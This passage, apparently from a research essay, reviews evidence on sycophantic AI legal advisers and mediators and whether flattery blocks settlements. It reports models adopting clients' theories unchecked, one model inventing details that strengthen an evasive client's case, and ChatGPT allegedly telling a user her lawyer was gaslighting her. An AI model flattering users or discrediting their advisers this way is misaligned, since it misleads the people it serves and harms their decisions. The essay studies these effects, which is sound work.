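| Model | Facts collected | Facts handled correctly | Issues resolved | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.837 | 0.583 | 0.541 | 0.934 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.787 | 0.530 | 0.467 | 0.936 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.732 | 0.518 | 0.425 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.730 | 0.531 | 0.348 | 0.873 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.770 | 0.520 | 0.347 | 0.876 |
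| Kimi K2.6 | 0.730 | 0.489 | 0.358 | 0.868 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.730 | 0.482 | 0.348 | 0.851 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.805 | 0.441 | 0.257 | 0.741 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.202 | 0.102 | 0.050 | 0.268 |

GPT-5.5 did best overall, collecting 84% of the facts but handling only 58% correctly. The gap between those figures measures more than flattery, because a model that doesn't know the law will also fail to correct a client. LegalOne-8B, a model specialized in law, has the smallest gap in the table only because it collected so few facts.

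One case shows more clearly how a model can adopt a client's theory. The client believed an employer had underpaid a performance bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95% of the facts, but it handled only 10% of the facts correctly and resolved none of the legal issues. It had pursued the client's theory without first checking whether any contract or company policy entitled the client to the bonus. A client would find this hard to detect because everything in the memo had a basis in the conversation.

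Another client gave short, evasive answers about an online report and a photograph. Kimi K2.6 supplied the missing details and made the case stronger than the client had described. It treated the report as fabricated and the person in the photograph as identifiable.

The models did worse with clients who were reluctant to talk or who deferred to the lawyer. Clients who challenged the lawyer affected their performance much less. If mediators behave similarly, the parties most inclined to rely on a mediator may get the least reliable analysis.

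DLawBench does not score forecasts of the client's chance of winning, and it tests advice to only one side of each case. A more direct test, which neither ELEPHANT nor DLawBench runs, would give a model the same case file twice, once as the plaintiff's adviser and once as the defendant's, and ask for the client's chance of winning each time. If the answers were 70% for the plaintiff and 55% for the defendant, the excess optimism would be 0.25, which is too much for a deal when each side's costs are 0.10.

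An honest forecast would also need information the client can't supply. When Lera and colleagues predicted the outcomes of civil cases, the strongest signal was how comparable earlier cases had ended. A model that relies on the client's story instead may just repeat the client's confidence. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) calls this "certainty matching" and lists it as a form of sycophancy. Another form is omission, in which the model leaves out concerns because raising them would be uncomfortable. A model could therefore encourage a plaintiff to expect victory without saying "you would win".

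### Is sycophancy falling?

Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and September 2025, and developers have released newer models since then, so the scores should be read as a record of earlier models. OpenAI said it had worked to minimize sycophancy in GPT-5, one of the models tested. GPT-5 cleared both writers about half as often as GPT-4o did, but it was more likely to accept both writers' framing.

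DLawBench includes more recent models and several successive versions. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the share of facts handled correctly rose from 0.530 to 0.583. The share collected rose by about the same amount, so the gap between the two hardly changed. From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, the gap narrowed from 0.25 to 0.20, partly because the newer version collected fewer facts. These changes are small and the measure is indirect, so they do not establish that sycophancy is falling. They also can't be compared with the ELEPHANT scores, which measure something else.

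The problem may persist because developers train models partly on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. Cheng and colleagues found that 38% of the preferred answers to advice questions were validating, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Training on this modest difference rewards the model for pleasing the user.

Simple remedies did not work well in their tests. When they rewrote the posts in the third person, GPT-4o cleared both writers in 35% of pairs instead of 40%, and Llama 3.3 70B showed no improvement. Telling models to be less validating "when it is appropriate" tended to make them validate either almost everyone or almost no one. Further training worked better in some cases. One version of a small Llama model, which they trained to value responsibility, cleared both writers in 23% of pairs.

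### AI mediators in a shared conversation

The tests above used general-purpose models, and a system built for mediation might behave differently. One research team has studied models as mediators, using an invented dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer thinks the seller sent the wrong one and wants a refund, the seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other.

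Hale, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, asked 106 people to compare messages that GPT-4 and inexperienced human mediators had written for the same disputes. Of these, 71 preferred the model's messages and 35 preferred the humans'. The researchers then observed 98 disputes mediated by human novices and asked GPT-4o when it would have stepped in. When the novice's timing was more like the model's, 11% of disputes ended in impasse, compared with 29% of the rest.

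That difference could be due to chance, and it doesn't show that the model would have prevented the other failures. In a calm dispute, both the novice and the model might stay silent, which would count as similar timing in a case that was likely to settle anyway. Comparing the reasons for stepping in gave a similar and statistically stronger result, but no model mediated any of these disputes.

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people each played the seller in a dispute with a buyer played by GPT-4o. They had GPT-5, a human novice or no one as a mediator. GPT-5 was better than the human novices at reducing negative emotion, and it suggested more trade-offs. There was weaker evidence that it helped the parties find deals that were better for both.

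These results are encouraging about anger and missed trade-offs, but we can learn little from them about mutual optimism. Everyone shared one chat, so the mediator could not privately tell each side a different story. If either party walked away, neither received a bonus and no trial followed, so neither side could overrate its chances of winning one.

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) describes a system in which language models play both the disputants and the mediator. Researchers could use it to test a flattering mediator cheaply, though simulated parties may not respond to flattery as people do.

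### A private conversation before the negotiation

Human mediators often use private sessions to challenge a party. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators for *MedAIting with the Mediators*, and 13 of them hold such sessions to ask questions that would be awkward in front of the other side. One mediator's example was "Could you actually pay this?"

In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) built an AI system that talks privately with each party before the parties meet. Separate modules, all running on GPT-4o, estimate what the party wants, conduct the conversation, check each draft message and write a summary for a human mediator. During each conversation, the system has no information about the other parties' preferences.

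In the first study, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Each talked for eight to ten minutes, 20 with the AI system and 18 with a professional human mediator. The AI system estimated the students' preferences with 36% less error than the human mediators did. But 36.6% of its messages contained affirming content, about twice the rate for human mediators, and users often commented that it was "too positive".

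The students also rated, before and after the conversation, how important each issue was to them. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.20 after talking to the AI system and fell by 0.36 after talking to a human mediator. Bergen and Kraus interpret the rise as a sign that the students were becoming entrenched. A party that cares more about every issue is willing to trade less, which could make agreement harder even if its expectations about winning stay the same. The groups were small, and the study does not show that the affirmation caused the change.

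The researchers then revised the system's instructions so that it challenged vague answers, asked students to imagine the roommates' point of view, and asked how likely their plans were to succeed and what they would do otherwise. Another 22 students tried the revised system. The ratings in the table are average changes on a five-point scale.

| | First AI version | Human mediators | Revised AI version |
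|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with affirming content | 36.6% | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| Trust in the mediator | +0.67 | +0.64 | +0.41* |
| Confidence in a good outcome for everyone | +0.80 | +0.73 | +0.41* |
| Confidence in negotiating | +0.34* | +0.91 | +0.73 |

\* Not statistically significant.

After the revision, affirmation fell to slightly below the human rate, so AI mediators don't have to flatter. The change may have reduced trust somewhat, though the samples are too small to be sure. In the first version, the checking module rejected only 2.6% of draft messages, probably because each affirming message seemed harmless by itself. In the revised version, it intervened in 22.2%.

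Nobody checked whether the students' estimates of their own prospects were realistic, and nobody checked such estimates in the studies of the jersey dispute either. Confidence in a good outcome for everyone differs from expecting to beat an opponent, and it might even make a person more willing to compromise. No negotiation followed the students' conversations, so that study also does not show whether affirmation led to fewer agreements.

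Bergen and Kraus plan to run their system for all the parties to a dispute at the same time. The same model would talk privately with each side, and researchers could ask each party, before and after those conversations, what it expects to get if the talks fail.

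## Does flattering AI advice make people less willing to settle?

Flattery can prevent a deal only if it changes what a party will accept. Researchers have not measured this effect directly, but they have tested whether flattering AI advice makes people more certain that they are right, less willing to make amends after a quarrel, or more extreme in their decisions. The results of the two most relevant sets of experiments seem to conflict.

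### Quarrels in which the AI takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines personal conflicts. Several of the researchers also worked on ELEPHANT. *Science* published the study in 2026, but the figures here come from the preprint. The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed something the user had done, counting only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. The models approved about 50% more often than people did. For 2,000 Reddit posts where the consensus was that the writer had behaved badly, the models said the writer was not at fault 51% of the time.

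Two experiments then tested how such answers affect the people who read them. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict and imagined themselves as the person at fault. Each read an AI response that either endorsed that person's behavior or agreed with the Reddit consensus that it was wrong. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. One version of the model endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other did not.

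Participants in both experiments rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing or changing their behavior. The table compares people who got the flattering AI with those who got a non-flattering one.

| | Imagined conflict | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 points (62% higher) | +1.04 points (25% higher) |
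| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 points (28% lower) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |

The second column is a better guide to negotiation because its participants were parties to the conflict. The effects there are smaller, perhaps because people already have firm views about their own quarrels. The effects also varied little with participants' personality or attitude to AI, which suggests that flattery works on people who aren't naive too.

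One possible reason for the drop in willingness is that the flattering AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. A negotiator who never considers that point of view may be surprised when the other side refuses an offer.

Willingness to repair a friendship differs from willingness to settle. A party can accept a compromise without apologizing, or apologize and still ask for too much money. Nobody made or received an offer in these experiments, and the ratings record only what people said they would do.

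The result is also hard to interpret because every participant got AI advice, so there was no group to show how people would have responded without it. In the first experiment, the alternative to flattery was a response that said the person was wrong. In the second, willingness to repair averaged roughly 4.4 with the flattering AI and 4.9 with the other. If people who had talked to no one would have averaged 4.9, flattery caused the whole difference, but if they would have averaged 4.4, flattery did nothing and the other AI made people more conciliatory. The difference is therefore enough to choose between a flattering mediator and a frank one, but not to tell whether a flattering mediator is worse than none.

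### Decisions that moved toward the middle

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included the missing group in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They recruited about 1,500 American adults, each of whom made ten decisions drawn at random from a list of 30. The decisions included how much to invest, how much money to give to a stranger, and how many dull counting jobs to take on for pay.

After reading about each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions without AI. Before making the others, they chatted for up to four minutes with an AI model (GPT-4o or GPT-5.2), which had either no extra instruction or an instruction to make them feel confident in their leaning.

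Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the final choices of people who had initially leaned in opposite directions. If the AI pushed people further in the direction they already leaned, those inclined to give a lot would give more, those inclined to give little would give less, and the gap would grow. The table gives the gap in standard deviations, a measure of how much choices vary from person to person.

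| Before deciding | Share of the AI's arguments that supported the participant's leaning | Gap between the two groups' choices |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary AI | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic AI | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary AI was sycophantic by this measure and also tended to agree with participants and compliment them in all 30 tasks. Yet it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic version lost nearly all of this benefit, but it did not push people further apart than the no-chat group. The small remaining difference could be due to chance.

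Few researchers expected this. Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that a sycophantic AI would widen the gap.

This is probably because even a slanted adviser can tell people something they had overlooked. More than a third of the ordinary AI's arguments went against the participant's leaning, and participants were most likely to have missed those arguments. For example, when one participant was leaning toward taking on more counting jobs, the AI agreed that this could increase the participant's earnings but warned that repetitive work often feels longer than people expect. In tasks with a correct answer, chatting with the ordinary AI also made people's answers 0.12 standard deviations more accurate.

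Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether their ordinary AI was unusually restrained. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less slanted than the ordinary AI in the experiment, and all were less slanted than the more sycophantic version. Since 2024, newer models have shown no clear trend in slant.

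These results would be reassuring if an ordinary chatbot had the same effect on two opponents. Suppose their estimates conflict by 0.24 and their combined losses from a fight would be 0.20, so no deal is possible. If each talked to an AI and this reduced the conflict by a fifth, to about 0.19, a deal would become possible, even though the AI slightly favored whichever opponent it was talking to. But this is an extrapolation, because none of the 30 tasks was a negotiation.

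A mediator that flatters both sides would also be more one-sided than either version in the experiment, because it tells each party only that its position is strong. Across tasks, each extra percentage point of supporting arguments weakened the AI's moderating effect by about 0.011 standard deviations. If that trend stayed linear, an AI that raised only supporting arguments would widen the gap by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with no chat. No AI in the experiment was that one-sided on average, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

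The AI's choice of arguments predicted its effect better than its tone did, and flattering language was the weakest predictor. A mediator could therefore be warm toward both parties without doing much harm, as long as it also told each party where its case was weak.

### More confident, but not always for good reason

Participants who had chatted with the ordinary AI were more certain that their choice was the best one for them, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in the others. The added certainty seems reasonable where their answers had also improved.

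The more sycophantic AI raised certainty by more than the ordinary AI did, but seemed to reduce errors by less. Batista and Griffiths found something similar in their number puzzle, where people grew more confident after seeing examples that merely fit their guess.

Greater certainty can make a settlement harder to reach even if it leaves a party's estimated chance of winning, and therefore its minimum terms, unchanged. Someone who is sure of an estimate has less reason to revise it when the other side refuses an offer. Suppose two plaintiffs each put their chance of winning at 0.65, one after a quick guess and the other after a long conversation in which an AI agreed with every point. If the defendant firmly refuses an offer, the first might take this as a sign that 0.65 was too high, while the second is more likely to conclude that the defendant is being stubborn.

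### Why the results differ

A third study suggests that the choice of comparison group explains some of the disagreement among studies. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared flattering AI with a neutral AI that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment, 1,099 people considered conflict scenarios. After a single conversation, those who talked to the flattering AI were no more inclined to blame the other person, and no less inclined to consider that person's perspective, than those who talked to the neutral AI.

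So part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the frank AI making people more conciliatory. But the two studies measured slightly different things. A person can feel entirely in the right, and refuse to apologize, without blaming the other person more than before.

The experiments also measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues asked people how they felt and what they intended to do, while most of the decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiments involved real money. People may express a strong opinion after a flattering chat and then act more cautiously when a mistake would cost them money. But this probably isn't the whole explanation. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked people how sure they were that the right choice lay on the side they had first favored, and the ordinary AI did not push the two groups apart on that measure either.

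The subject of the conversation may matter more. Someone who admits fault in a quarrel has to think worse of themselves, unlike someone who decides to invest a little less. Conlon and Schwardmann found no difference between moral and other tasks, but their moral tasks concerned matters such as giving to a stranger, not the participant's own past behavior. They accept that sycophancy could do more harm when a person's identity or ego is involved.

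The AI also usually had more balanced information than it would in a personal quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann supplied an opening message that described the decision impartially and stated the participant's initial leaning. Participants could edit the message, but the AI usually had the facts it needed to argue for either choice. In a personal quarrel, it receives only one person's account, and it can hardly present the other side's best argument if that account leaves it out.

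According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that standard models had no effect on people's political attitudes on four highly polarized issues, but models explicitly instructed to be sycophantic, or to be the opposite, sometimes shifted them. The title of that study, *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, therefore seems to describe models that are more sycophantic than usual. These results fit the difference between the ordinary and more sycophantic versions in the 30 tasks.

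Parties to a negotiation share something with the participants in both main experiments. They usually have a grievance and tell the story in their own favor, like the people who discussed their own quarrels, and they have something to lose by being wrong, like the people who made paid decisions. A couple dividing their property after a bitter separation is probably closer to the first group, while two companies haggling over a delivery price are probably closer to the second.

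A mediator that has heard both parties has information that an AI adviser to one of them lacks. Even a somewhat sycophantic AI mediator might do some good if it used this information to tell each side what the other will say. But if it tells each party only the facts that favor that party, the extra information gives it more material for flattery.

### Losing interest in other people's advice

Studying a single conversation may also understate the effect of flattery, because people who like an AI's advice may come to rely on it. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' five main studies of how flattering AI affects people's relationships, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a flattering or a neutral AI, then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the flattering AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and were more likely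 to feel that they had already talked about the situation enough. The effects were small, at about 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations.

In a longer study, 1,364 people had either 12 conversations with an AI over three weeks or none. By the end, those who talked to a flattering AI were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real-life conversations than people who talked to a neutral AI, with ratings of 5.51 and 5.70 out of 7, respectively. They also said they were more likely to act on the AI's advice.

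The flattering AI did not make people more certain of their views than the neutral one did, and it did not lead them to rate themselves more favorably against the average person. They also spent no less time with others, so their friends could still contradict them, although the AI had given them slightly less reason to ask what their friends thought.

A flattered party's own lawyer is often the person most likely to tell it that its claim is weak. After an AI has praised the claim, the lawyer may seem unsympathetic. The study did not test this, and people may be more willing to hear bad news from someone they are paying. If the effect does extend to lawyers, a mediator's flattery could weaken one of the few checks on that flattery.

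People also seem to like being flattered. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled AIs, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, while people who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the flattering AI's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

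Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, found the more sycophantic AI slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But the ordinary AI was already flattering, so people may like the usual amount of flattery without wanting more. A party that trusts a mediator because it is pleasant to talk to will probably be too ready to believe the mediator's assurances.

### Lawsuits without a lawyer

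The closest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from people who sue without a lawyer and may rely on a chatbot. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million civil cases in US federal courts. Plaintiffs represented themselves in 11.3% of cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and in 16.9% afterward, and the share was still rising in 2025.

Court records do not show who used AI, so Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of AI writing in 12,842 complaints (the documents that begin a lawsuit). AI-written text tends to have sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary, and many of the words that AI models overuse. Cohen-Sasson ranked the complaints on each feature and flagged those with a high combined rank.

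Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored this high, so the method sometimes flags human writing. After subtracting that background rate, Cohen-Sasson estimated that 13.9% of the later complaints, excluding those on standard court forms, showed signs of AI drafting. The share of flagged complaints rose closely in step with the number of ChatGPT users, which makes the method more believable, though it cannot prove that any particular plaintiff used AI. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, mentions two other studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers.

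The table compares flagged and unflagged complaints from after ChatGPT's release. The last three rows cover only cases that had ended.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Apparently the plaintiff's first case | 79% | 70% |
| Dismissed by the court | 61% | 54% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 48% | 39% |
| Won by the plaintiff, among cases with a clear judgment | 6% | 8% |

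The flagged complaints looked more professional but did worse. The difference in wins could easily be due to chance, because only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment. The differences in dismissals and early endings are less likely to be due to chance, but many recent cases were still pending, so the final rates may differ.

Cohen-Sasson conjectures that sycophancy could be one reason, because a chatbot that accepts a plaintiff's version of events may make a weak claim seem stronger than it is. Cohen-Sasson offers two other explanations. An AI may be better at adding citations than at setting out the facts a judge needs, or it may make suing so easy that people file claims they would once have dropped.

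That last explanation does not require anyone to be too optimistic. Suppose a successful claim would bring in $10,000 and writing the complaint takes $1,000 worth of effort. The claim is worth filing if the chance of success is above 10%. If an AI reduces the effort to $100, the threshold falls to 1%. More weak claims will then reach the courts and fail, even if every plaintiff judges the odds correctly. Sycophancy would add claims with almost no chance of success, from plaintiffs who believe their chances are good, but the court records would look much the same in either case.

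We can also learn little about settlement from these figures, because Cohen-Sasson's definition of dismissal excludes cases that the parties settled or the plaintiff withdrew. If flattery had made these plaintiffs hold out for too much, we would expect them to settle less often than similar plaintiffs who didn't use AI. To test this, researchers would have to compare the two groups' settlement rates for claims of similar strength, but the strength of a claim is hard to judge from a complaint.

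### A settlement that came under attack

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America claims in a lawsuit that a chatbot encouraged Graciela Dela Torre to undo a settlement. She had sued the company over disability benefits. They settled in January 2024, and she gave up any further claims. A year later, she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he replied that the settlement had ended it permanently.

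In a complaint filed against OpenAI on March 4, 2026, Nippon Life (2026) alleges that Dela Torre then showed the lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her (manipulating her into doubting her own judgment). ChatGPT allegedly said that he was. She then fired her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the case. Nippon Life says ChatGPT drafted the motion.

The judge refused in February 2025, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". She later made Nippon Life a defendant in another lawsuit. The company says she prepared 44 motions and similar requests in that lawsuit with ChatGPT's help, and that another of her filings cited a case that does not exist.

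Nippon Life is suing OpenAI, but not Dela Torre, alleging that OpenAI interfered with a contract, abused the legal process and practiced law without a license. It is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026).

OpenAI denies the claims and has asked the court to dismiss them. According to Realtid's *OpenAI slår ifrån sig*, which draws on a Reuters report, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a person and has no legal knowledge or skill, and that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool to do so. OpenAI also says that users agree not to treat the service as a substitute for professional advice.

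The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, when Kalish wrote about it. Part of the dispute is whether old licensing laws apply to software. Pierga (2026) argues in *GPT, Esquire* that a person who did what ChatGPT allegedly did would probably have been practicing law without a license, but that courts have not yet decided how to treat an algorithm's answers.

Even if Nippon Life's account is accurate, it does not show that ChatGPT gave Dela Torre the idea of challenging the settlement. By the company's own timeline, she wrote to her lawyer about doing so several days before she showed ChatGPT his reply. ChatGPT allegedly then discredited the one adviser who had told her that she could not win. That would be a more serious version of the effect Ibrahim and colleagues found, in which people expected that being understood by those close to them would take more effort.

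The case also suggests that flattery can continue after a deal, a problem the bargaining calculations leave out. A defendant settles partly to end the dispute. In the earlier example of a $100,000 claim, the defendant would pay up to $60,000 to avoid a trial. If it expected a 10% chance that the plaintiff would try to reopen the case, costing it $20,000 in legal fees, it would pay no more than $58,000. The bargaining range would shrink by $2,000, although neither side had changed its estimate of who would win. One disputed lawsuit cannot show how common such attempts are, or whether chatbots are making them more common.

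### Both opponents at once

None of these studies gave AI advice to both sides of one live negotiation. The people who discussed their quarrels did so without the other person, who received no advice and could not respond. In the 30 tasks, people who leaned in opposite directions decided separately and did not have to agree. The court records show signs of AI use by plaintiffs, but not what advice the defendants received.

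Results for individuals are not enough to predict what would happen to pairs. If flattery affects some people much more than others, some pairs can fail to reach a deal they would otherwise have made, even though the average effect seems harmless, as in the earlier example of a tilt that varied between private sessions. An experiment that reported only the average change in people's estimates would miss those pairs.

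Opponents also respond to each other, which could make flattery more or less harmful. A refusal might make a flattered party less optimistic, as it would for Fey and Ramsay's rational parties. But the party could also ask the mediator what the refusal meant. If the mediator replied that the other side was bluffing, it would explain away the best evidence that its earlier advice was wrong. The experiments described here end before the other side can refuse anything.

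Babcock and colleagues' motorcycle case would be a convenient way to test this, because both sides receive the same file and researchers already know how often students fail to settle without a mediator. Giving each side a private AI session would show whether flattery changes their predictions of the award, their offers, or how often they reach a deal.
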